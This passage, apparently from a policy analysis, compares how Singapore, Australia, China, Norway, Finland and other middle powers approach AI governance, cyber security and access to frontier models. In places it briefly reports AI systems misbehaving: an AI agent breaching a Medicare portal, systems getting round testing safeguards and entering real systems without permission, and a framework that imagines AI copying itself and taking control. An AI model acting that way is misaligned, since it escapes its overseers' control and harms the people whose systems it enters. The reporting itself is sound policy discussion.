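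The same speech by Ong gives stronger evidence, but for a piece of software. A Google feature that stops people in Singapore from installing suspicious apps had blocked more than 2.9 million attempts on 685,000 devices by February 2026, and Google is now introducing it in other countries. Some of the blocked apps may have been harmless, but the blocked attempts can at least be counted. Training is harder to measure because nobody can count the mistakes it prevents. Organisers tend to report attendance, such as the more than 14,000 people who came to Singapore's cyber week in 2025.

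Crisis exercises come closer to a real test. The UN institute UNIDIR has held them in eight Asia-Pacific countries. In a tabletop exercise, officials work through an invented attack that gets worse in stages and decide who does what at each stage. They soon notice if two agencies both think they are in charge, or if the plan relies on an email system that the attacker has switched off. *Preparing for cyber crises before they occur* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes the exercises as a way to test crisis plans, clarify roles and improve coordination. Repeating the same exercise a year later would show the organisers whether anyone had fixed the problems.

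UNIDIR has also started to work on AI directly. It held a workshop on AI and cyber security with Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency in Putrajaya from 24 to 26 November 2026, according to *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity* (Lopez Conte, 2026). The timing was good because Malaysia was about to help lead the first meeting of the UN's group on basic cyber capacities.

### What ministers said in October 2026

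News in September that an AI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal changed the discussion in both countries. At least three Singaporean members of parliament asked how their government was managing the risks of AI agents. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) takes its headline from the answer given by Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the digital ministry. His minister, Josephine Teo, had called on 2 October for several layers of protection, including better cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on what AI may do. Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, reports that Singapore also wants to promote international cooperation on AI safety.

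The cyber week began on 13 October. K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, among others. He told reporters that Singapore and many other countries wanted early warning, and wanted to know immediately and exactly what had happened when an AI system caused an incident. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) quotes his reason: "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies." *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that countries made the same request to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed meeting during the week.

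In CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026), Shanmugam said the companies generally showed "an attitude of cooperation". That is a very weak commitment because it sets no deadline. If a government heard about the next breach three months late, the companies would not have broken any promise.

That morning, Shanmugam had also launched Singapore's Cybersecurity Strategy 2026, which is largely domestic. The government will look for threats continuously, strengthen its national command centre and, from 2027, block known malicious websites across the country. It also intends to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

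The next day, Teo promised ASEAN's ministers another S$30 million over five years for the training centre, to improve incident response and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the official summaries in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Speeches*. Her promise is much firmer than anything the companies offered because it has an amount, a period and a recipient. She listed AI among the growing threats, along with ransomware and persistent hacking groups. The ministers welcomed an ASEAN cyber security strategy for 2026 to 2030 and called for closer cooperation on ransomware, scams and the risks of new technology. On 15 October, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan asked governments and technology companies to agree on shared norms.

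Australian ministers focused on attackers. In CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* (2026), assistant foreign minister Matt Thistlethwaite argued on 15 October that countries must work together against more sophisticated cyberattacks and cross-border crime. Twelve days later, Australia's cyber agency called AI an "unprecedented" threat. The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than before, and said hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Defence minister Richard Marles urged people to update their computers.

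Marles's advice on misuse is sound and would work equally well in Fiji. Shanmugam's request dealt with a different problem. Governments depend on companies to tell them what the companies' AI systems have done, and no software update can change that.

### Training without access

Capacity building is arguably the most practical help one country can give another on AI. Most attacks still succeed through ordinary weaknesses, and Home Affairs counts human error as a factor in 60% of data breaches. A team trained to isolate an infected network can do so whichever AI model the attacker used, and will still be there if the country changes suppliers. Australia and Singapore can provide this help without permission from the US government or an AI company, which they would need to provide access to a frontier model.

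The objection is that training does not change the balance of power. A well-trained official in Vanuatu cannot examine a model that its developer has not released, and has no way of knowing that an AI agent has entered a government system if the developer does not disclose it and the agent leaves few traces. Defence also increasingly needs the strongest models, as Singapore assumes in its own strategy. If attackers use AI to find software flaws in minutes, even a well-trained team searching by hand will fall behind.

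When reporters asked Shanmugam who should get advanced AI tools for cyber security, he compared the tools to powerful weapons and defended careful limits on access. He is right that releasing them to everyone would also give them to criminals. But someone has to decide who is trustworthy, and at present that is an American company or the American government. Singapore is rich, well connected and has a testing institute, so it will probably be among the first to get access. Most Pacific states have none of these advantages, and the limits could easily exclude them unintentionally.

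On balance, capacity building is the best help available against misuse, but it can't replace access or information. It makes both more useful, since a warning from OpenAI does little to help a ministry where nobody knows how to respond to it. It would be a mistake to offer training because it is easy to fund and then treat the problems of access and information as solved.

Australia could help close part of the gap without every government having its own access. Its Cyber RAPID teams already travel to Pacific countries on request. If the teams had approved access to a restricted model, they could use it to protect a partner's network and take it with them when they left, so the developer would keep control of it. American export rules or the developer's conditions might prevent this, so Australia would have to negotiate the arrangement before a crisis.

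Getting information from AI companies is a better subject for ASEAN cooperation. A developer can fairly safely ignore a request from Laos, but would find it harder to ignore one from the whole region. ASEAN already has a regional computer emergency response team, which could receive the companies' reports and pass them to all eleven members. As chair in 2027, Singapore could turn Shanmugam's request into a common ASEAN demand that sets a deadline in hours and lists what each report must contain. Compliance would still be voluntary, but the companies' governments and customers would know when a company had failed to comply.

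## China: global governance proposals and cooperation with developing countries

Most members of ASEAN have also signed up to a Chinese-led AI organisation based in Shanghai. China is the only country besides the United States with a large share of the world's AI computing power. It aims its AI diplomacy mainly at developing countries, few of which belong to the G7 or the network of testing institutes, and offers them models, training and a vote. Chinese officials name many of the same risks as European officials, but they also treat unequal access to AI as a danger in itself and want each state to write its own rules.

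### From cyberspace to AI

China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator published the International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace in March 2017. They based it on four principles: peace, sovereignty, shared governance and shared benefits. Sovereignty, the most important of these for what came later, means that every state may choose how to develop and regulate its own internet, and that no state should seek to dominate cyberspace or interfere in another's affairs. The strategy also gives the UN a leading role in writing international rules.

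President Xi Jinping applied the same ideas to AI in October 2023 by announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Under the initiative, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies, and supports talks on a new international AI institution within the UN framework. A plan for training and capacity building followed in 2024.

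China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own action plan. It has six principles and 13 actions, according to *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, Liang's (2025) column for the state news agency Xinhua. The preamble, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as an "international public good" and links the plan to promises governments had already made at the UN. Most of the actions concern development, such as building infrastructure, supplying data and using AI in public services.

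The action on safety, which is more relevant to accidents, calls for risk assessments, testing, shared information about threats and emergency response arrangements. A government would need these if a foreign AI system damaged its hospitals. But China addresses the plan to "all parties" and assigns no specific party a task or deadline, so on the scale of commitment the plan only names an action.

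China's most recent statement on cyber security is a position paper it submitted to the UN's Global Mechanism in July 2026. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) presents "digital sovereignty" as a new principle alongside cyber sovereignty. The Biden administration had treated the term "digital sovereignty" as a cover for protectionism. Many governments that buy all their AI from abroad will find China's position more appealing.

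### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a new AI body at the 2025 conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty founding it, as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

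The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Kenya. No Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the first signatories, according to India's World, an Indian foreign affairs magazine. Serbia, which hopes to join the EU, did sign. India did not join, which a commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university site, attributes partly to Pakistan's membership.

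WAICO was not yet operating in early November. On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, which takes effect after three ratifications. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on capacity building in the Global South, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

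Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match members that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build skills, coordinate their rules and technical standards, support open-source development and work with the UN. Members are also meant to address AI risks together, but none of the functions Magliveras lists includes inspecting companies, testing models or investigating accidents.

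A writer on Völkerrechtsblog, a website on international law, had argued for a much stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, rather like the International Atomic Energy Agency. China and its partners instead chose a body for cooperation, which more governments would sign up to but which can't compel developers to do anything.

The voting rules give China no veto. A Council of all members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 members will make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. But the low threshold for starting work creates a problem. Magliveras points out that with only three members, two would be a quorum and a single vote in favour could be enough, presumably if the other member abstained.

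Funding could influence WAICO more than votes do. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has lower contribution classes for poor countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund a body that advises governments on which AI to adopt. The Council has not yet written the financial rules that would deal with such conflicts of interest.

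WAICO is also slightly at odds with China's insistence on the UN. In a white paper of June 2026, the Chinese government urged countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel". A month later it founded WAICO in Shanghai as a separate organisation. The agreement commits WAICO to working with the UN process, and the UN's secretary-general attended the signing, but the 2023 initiative had referred to an institution within the UN framework.

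### Safety, access and control

The Chinese texts raise familiar concerns about misuse. The 2023 initiative lists terrorists and organised criminals as possible misusers of AI, and opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) warns that AI lowers the threshold for cyberattacks and conflicts between states and exposes critical infrastructure.

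China has also raised the risk of people losing control of AI. The 2023 initiative says AI must always remain under human control and calls for testing based on levels of risk. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a more explicit domestic safety framework, which considers the possibility that future systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. Few Western foreign ministries have written anything as direct. The second of four proposals in Xi's July 2026 speech was to make AI "secure and controllable", according to *Facing the questions of the AI era* in Global Times, a state newspaper.

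A safety researcher would take "controllable" to mean that people can correct a system or switch it off. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has also long described equipment that the state can trust and that foreigners cannot cut off. The word can equally describe a model that reliably censors what it is told to censor. British and Chinese diplomats could therefore agree on a sentence about human control in the Manchester Compact and still understand it differently.

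China is blunter about dependence than most governments. In its 2026 position paper, it complains that others are deliberately severing digital supply chains, which plainly refers to American controls. Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, as quoted in Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Neither statement addresses dependence on Chinese suppliers, and US plans likewise leave out dependence on American ones.

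China's argument linking these risks is roughly that access to AI is part of safety, because a country without AI cannot defend itself against people who have it or check what a foreign system is doing. China also argues that each country should decide what safe AI means at home, since each has its own laws and culture. Because every country is affected, it wants the rules to come from the UN, where every country has a seat. The Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quotes the position paper's warning that "small-circle governance" must not replace international governance.

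The first step is sound, and the Dutch cabinet makes a similar point about needing advanced models for defence. But access also helps attackers, and anyone can obtain open models. The second step is harder to reconcile with safety. An AI agent that escapes from a data centre in one country can break into computers in another, and the neighbour would want to know how the developer had tested it. If each state decides alone what counts as safe, the neighbour has no right to ask. China could accept foreign testers despite its principle of sovereignty, but it could also cite that principle to refuse them.

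### What China offers, and to whom

The Chinese government usually speaks of developing countries or the Global South rather than "like-minded partners". WAICO is open to all states and sets no political conditions for joining. Unlike the White House, China doesn't ask partners to copy its export controls. This approach suits military governments and monarchies, as well as democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, which would rather not choose a side.

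Xi made several specific offers in July 2026, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years;
- AI cooperation centres with six groupings, among them ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and the BRICS countries;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI.

The training offer specifies a number of places and a period, which makes it firmer than almost anything in the 2025 plan. But it is small, at about 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. MAZU may do more good, because a flood warning can save lives even in a country with hardly any AI specialists. Who runs the system, and whether local forecasters can keep it going without Chinese help, will determine whether it also creates a new dependence.

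On the day Xi spoke, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued an action plan on international AI cooperation. The plan has measures in eight areas, including better data, access to computing power and shared open-source communities, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative* records that Chinese regulators and other parties also proposed common arrangements for AI agents to connect to and trust each other. If such standards mean that agents in Jakarta and Nairobi can only work smoothly with Chinese ones, customers will find it hard to change suppliers.

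Open models are the most valuable part of China's offer to developing countries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of capable models, so no foreign government can switch off a copy that a partner already runs. China's offer of computing power is weaker, because it has far less than the United States and American export controls limit its supply of chips.

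It is uncertain how long Chinese companies will keep releasing the weights of their best models. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum hosted by Stanford University, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes speculation that they cannot, partly because training frontier models costs so much that they will need more revenue. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak institute, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that no company can charge much for a model when anyone can use its weights. If the releases stop, countries can keep using the models they have downloaded, but those models will soon be outdated.

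### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on AI exports in a draft list of 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and that other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

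The draft's exemption protects partners' use of Chinese models that have already been published. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could keep running one. Future models would still need a license under the simplified process, so officials could delay their release.

Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Remote access usually makes users more dependent on the supplier than a local copy would, because the supplier sees the traffic and can end the service. If the commerce ministry adopts the draft unchanged, partners will find it easier to use the most sensitive Chinese AI remotely than to obtain a copy.

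China has reasonable grounds for some of this. A model that helps people design weapons is dangerous whoever built it, and the Dutch cabinet wants to control AI exports too. The draft also looks milder than American chip controls, which shut out whole countries. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Xi's complaint about national security, or with Li Qiang's 2025 warning against technological monopolies and controls, reported in Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. China now claims the same right as the United States to decide which technology is too sensitive to share, though the two may differ in how often they use it.

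### Exchanges with Washington and London

China's relations with the two governments most active in testing AI were poor that autumn. On 9 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, urged the United States to give up double standards and political manipulation and deal with cyber risks through dialogue between equals. *Chinesisches Außenministerium* (2026), from the state broadcaster CRI, adds that she called cyber security a concern for both countries and said China fights hacking under its own laws. The report mentions no offer to jointly investigate a particular attack.

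China's foreign ministry also criticised Britain on 4 November, after Britain's annual cyber security report mentioned Chinese AI. CRI's *외교부 "영국의 사이버 안보 문제 정치화, 중·영 신뢰 증진에 도움 안 돼"* (2026) reports the ministry's reply that politicising cyber security does not help trust between the two countries. The timing was unhelpful for Burnham, who needs Chinese agreement for his G20 compact.

Governments everywhere deny hacking allegations, so these replies are little evidence of whether China would cooperate on AI accidents. They do show why sharing information about a dangerous AI system would be difficult in practice. That information often comes from the same agencies that track foreign hackers, and each side already suspects the other's evidence. The 2024 joint understanding on nuclear weapons avoided this problem because neither side had to hand over any evidence.

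### Two readings of the same offer

In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and says that every nation needs a seat at the table. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan thinks it could become a leading institution. Both were guests of the organisers, which may have made them reluctant to criticise. But Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*, an Indian commentary written without that constraint, also finds the offer well matched to developing countries' complaints.

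Their complaints have a basis. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), says developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. This is official Chinese opinion, but the claim is true of most of the groups that test models or write codes of conduct. Kenya was the only African founding member of the testing network. It has since signed the WAICO agreement and begun a digital dialogue with the EU, which suggests that its government is accepting offers of cooperation from all sides.

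In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could make China's approach normal without anyone adopting a Chinese law. An organisation brings officials together, trains them, sets standards and builds networks, and over time its methods come to look like international best practice. Members can then promote those methods in more powerful forums. He worries most that respect for sovereignty will in practice mean accepting state control of information.

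Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that as Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export models and American companies will face higher costs. This is probably right, but it gives the United States more reason for concern than a country like Kenya, where cheaper models are welcome. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees Chinese diplomacy shifting from infrastructure and its technical standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance as a whole.

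Veronika Blablová of CEIAS sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she doubts that it is mainly about norms. She expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. Her account fits the evidence best so far, because the agreement gives WAICO few powers to impose anything and Chinese models are already in use.

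The readings are also less opposed than they seem. China can sincerely want Tanzania to have better weather forecasts while also wanting its vote at the UN. The United States similarly mixes help with self-interest when it sells AI to allies. Since partners can't see Beijing's motives directly, they can watch how it acts when helping them would require a sacrifice.

| Evidence | Would support a serious offer | Would support influence and dependence |
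|---|---|---|
| Council votes | China sometimes loses and accepts the result | Decisions always follow China's position |
| Training | Officials learn to test and compare models from several countries | Officials learn to use Chinese products |
| Export licences | Partners get restricted models to run themselves | Partners get online access only |
| Technical standards | Customers can switch to other suppliers | Only Chinese systems work well together |
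| Faulty models | China warns members about flaws in Chinese models | Members hear about them from others |

The last test is the most revealing, because a warning about a Chinese product would hurt a Chinese company. It also matters most for safety. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. The supplier ought to disclose such weaknesses to governments that have been encouraged to build services on those models.

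WAICO's Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so members could ask now for one that tests widely used models, including Chinese ones, and sends the results to every member. China wants more ratifications, so Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia would have more influence over the plan before ratifying than afterwards.

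## Norway, Finland and other middle powers

Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the agreement to found China's new AI organisation. In September 2026 their presidents also signed a Norwegian–Finnish appeal for international control of frontier AI. Most of the appeal's other signatories are middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. They want more say over a technology they mostly buy from others.

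### The appeal

A week before world leaders met at the UN, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was discussing AI with foreign colleagues. Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had just warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes Støre as saying that if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, "we" would have stepped in. The comparison is a good one, but Norway would find it harder to step in on AI because, although it has its own arms companies, no Norwegian company builds frontier models.

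On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal in New York. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes up less than a page. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They make three demands:

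1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

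A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers a response. For example, governments might agree to meet once a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

The appeal starts with AI systems that misbehave without any attacker, whereas most of the strategies described so far start with misuse or economic competition. Stubb also worries about misuse, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that he mentioned biological weapons and AI-controlled weapons in an interview with Politico. The leaders address dependence on foreign suppliers only indirectly, in their wish not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

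The appeal is a weak commitment. It has no date, budget or responsible body, and it proposes only to "explore" a new institution. Its first demand is also oddly put, because companies can't make a test mandatory by writing protocols. A test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Governments would have to pass laws for that, and none of the leaders who signed promised to do so at home.

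### Who signed and who stayed out

According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch. They included Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Denmark, Singapore and Spain. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Support was not limited to democracies, as the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

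By 25 September, the list of signatory countries had grown to 26. France was missing at first but joined on 23 September, while Italy and Poland had not joined. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* had warned readers not to treat a missing signature as opposition. Perspektif similarly cautions that von der Leyen's signature does not commit each EU member state.

The signatories have expertise in AI despite lacking frontier companies. At least six of the ten founding members of the international testing network took part: Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore and, through von der Leyen, the EU. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by the day after the launch. South Korea had not signed either.

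Britain's absence was the most awkward for the organisers, because Britain has the best-known testing institute and wanted its own agreement. Critics attacked Prime Minister Andy Burnham for staying out. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* (in Norwegian), he replied in his speech to the General Assembly that his G20 plan could include initiatives from others, "such as the proposal from Norway this week". He may not have wanted to arrive at the G20 with a text that the United States and China had already declined to sign.

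The absence of those two countries matters more in the long run. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres urged the countries leading AI development to strengthen their dialogue and called for work on a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. Aguirre (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' words on pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

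### From New York to Paris

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which credits the Norwegian–Finnish appeal as part of the groundwork.

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists only six governments for the same declaration but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

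The organisers gained Britain, Japan and three leading American companies but lost most of the governments that had backed the appeal, including Germany, Denmark, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part.

| Subject | September appeal | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
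| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Common categories and timely sharing among companies and governments |
| International body | Explore an institution that can set standards and enable verification | Use the existing network of testers; explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Shutting down models | Human control as a general principle | Developers build in ways to shut down models they control, including during training |
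| Liability | Nothing | Laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |

The companies signed softer wording on testing. They will support outside evaluation in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". At present, they largely decide who may test their models. Anthropic was arguably following existing practice when it declined to let Britain's institute test its latest model before release.

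In another, much firmer passage, the signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This could matter a great deal in a country with demanding standards, but few countries have any standards for frontier models, and the declaration does not oblige them to write any.

The most useful promises for small countries are less prominent. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods and the results of stress tests. A government without a testing institute could then at least compare models before buying one. The declaration also promises secure channels for whistleblowers, who may be the first to know that a company has hidden a problem. None of these promises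 has a deadline. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak and sets no shared limits on risk.

On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed a separate statement. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they will explore cooperation in six areas, including computing infrastructure and defence. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a Norwegian government centre, would share good practice on testing and what they know about the risks of advanced models. The ministers also want their governments' international initiatives to reinforce each other, which should help repair the September split.

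The British–Norwegian statement names the ministries that will coordinate the work, but it creates no legal obligations and depends on "available resources". Norway probably has more to gain from it than from another declaration, because Norwegian officials could learn from testers who have worked on unreleased models.

### What Germany and Canada had planned

What Merz signed went well beyond Germany's plans of two and a half years earlier. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's cabinet adopted Germany's Strategy for International Digital Policy in February 2024. Its nine principles for German diplomacy included human rights online, an open internet, trusted cross-border data flows, technical standards and technology partnerships based on shared values. AI was one subject among many, and the government meant to work through established bodies such as the EU, the G7, the OECD and the UN.

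Unlike that plan, the appeal deals only with frontier AI, raises the possibility of a new international institution, and has supporters that include governments few Germans would say share their values. Including these governments is sensible, because a dangerous AI system could go wrong in a data centre in the Gulf.

German policy began to change soon after the cabinet adopted the strategy. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Germany, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for instance by helping non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list Norway, Finland or Denmark as signatories, though Finland and Denmark were represented through the EU. The two governments that led the appeal in 2026 were therefore not among the first to act on these risks.

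Merz seems to have been responding to the events of 2026 more than carrying out a plan. A leader can respond quickly, but the 2024 strategy does not instruct German officials to pursue mandatory testing or a new institution. Germany's absence from the Paris Declaration may reflect this, although there could be other reasons. Black Forest Labs, a German AI company, did sign the declaration.

Canada's record is more consistent. It signed the Seoul statement, and the Prime Minister of Canada lists it as a supporter of the February 2025 Paris summit declaration. Prime Minister Mark Carney backed the Norwegian–Finnish appeal at its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared on the day of Macron's meeting, and the Canadian AI company Cohere signed as well.

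The appeal's second demand, for common standards and shared evaluation, matches what Canada was already doing. Canada's safety institute belongs to the testing network and has agreed to work with Australian and British testers. But in the first demand, Carney asked the world for mandatory testing, which Canadian law does not require. If he introduced such a requirement, other signatories would have a model to copy and developers would take the demand more seriously.

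### Denmark and France in the Clingendael study

In April 2026, Clingendael published a study comparing Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore as possible models for Dutch AI diplomacy. The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned the work while preparing its own strategy. The researchers read policy documents, met experts and national representatives, and then scored each country on four subjects: research on AI safety and auditing; responsibility, privacy and sovereignty; promotion of investment; and the search for international consensus. They describe the study as exploratory, and the scores are best read as informed judgements.

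Events have since overtaken some of the findings on international work.

| Country | Clingendael's finding, April 2026 | What the government did by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Withdrew from efforts to build consensus | Promised a G20 agreement; signed the Paris Declaration |
| Denmark | Limited international presence | Signed the appeal but not the Paris Declaration |
| France | Strong at bringing countries together | Joined the appeal two days late; hosted the Paris meeting |
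| Singapore | Seeks consensus, starting with bilateral and technical work | Signed the appeal but not the Paris Declaration |

Denmark's AI strategy of December 2024 is mainly domestic. It provides for a taskforce on AI in public services, a research centre on AI in society, Danish-language models and free access to Danish text for training them. The Danish government was worried that American companies build most large language models from American data, and that the models reflect American norms. Only a brief passage near the end of the strategy concerns other countries, covering EU negotiations, a European alliance on language models and the EU's testing facilities.

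Denmark's separate strategy for technology diplomacy, revised in May 2024, is more relevant to partners. Its four priorities are dialogue with the technology industry, responsible governance of technologies such as AI, security cooperation, and global norms. Denmark was the first country to send an ambassador to Silicon Valley. It later reduced its presence there to make room for an EU office, as European governments became more interested in regulating technology companies than in doing business with them. This makes a small country somewhat less visible, but companies are more likely to respond to the EU.

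Clingendael's verdict on Denmark is slightly harsh, given that Clingendael itself describes this second strategy. The official lists of signatories partly support the verdict. Denmark signed the Paris text of February 2025 and the appeal, but is not listed as a signatory of the Seoul statement or the Paris Declaration.

France gets a better assessment for its international work. It held the February 2025 AI summit with India and followed it that November with a business summit on adopting AI. France had set aside almost €2.5 billion for its national AI strategy, and Mistral, Europe's leading developer of language models, is French. Macron also has an industry to promote when he invites people to discuss AI safety, which may be one reason chief executives attend.

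The French testing institute, INESIA, coordinates the work of existing agencies and has no separate legal status. Clingendael calls it a "European" institute, but the French name in Clingendael's own footnote includes the word "national". INESIA has published results from the international network's joint test of AI agents, so France can provide partners with evidence as well as host meetings.

The study's chapter on France also leaves out the country's International Digital Strategy, which partners would want to read. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Digital Diplomacy* (2026) lists this strategy, which is separate from the national AI strategy, and calls digital diplomacy one of the ministry's priorities. Clingendael judged French diplomacy largely by its summits and investments, which are easier to see than the work of its diplomats.

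Clingendael warned that most of the policies it examined were too new to evaluate meaningfully. Within months, for example, a new British prime minister reversed the country's reputation for avoiding international agreements. Clingendael also warned that all four countries invest heavily in AI. A government with less money may learn more from how Singapore chooses a few subjects than from how much France spends.

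### Are middle powers stronger together?

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) asks whether middle powers have any control over their situation. It argues that advances in AI are making them anxious about their cyber security, but that earlier cyber crises show they are stronger working together than apart. This argument depends on several premises, some more likely to be true than others.

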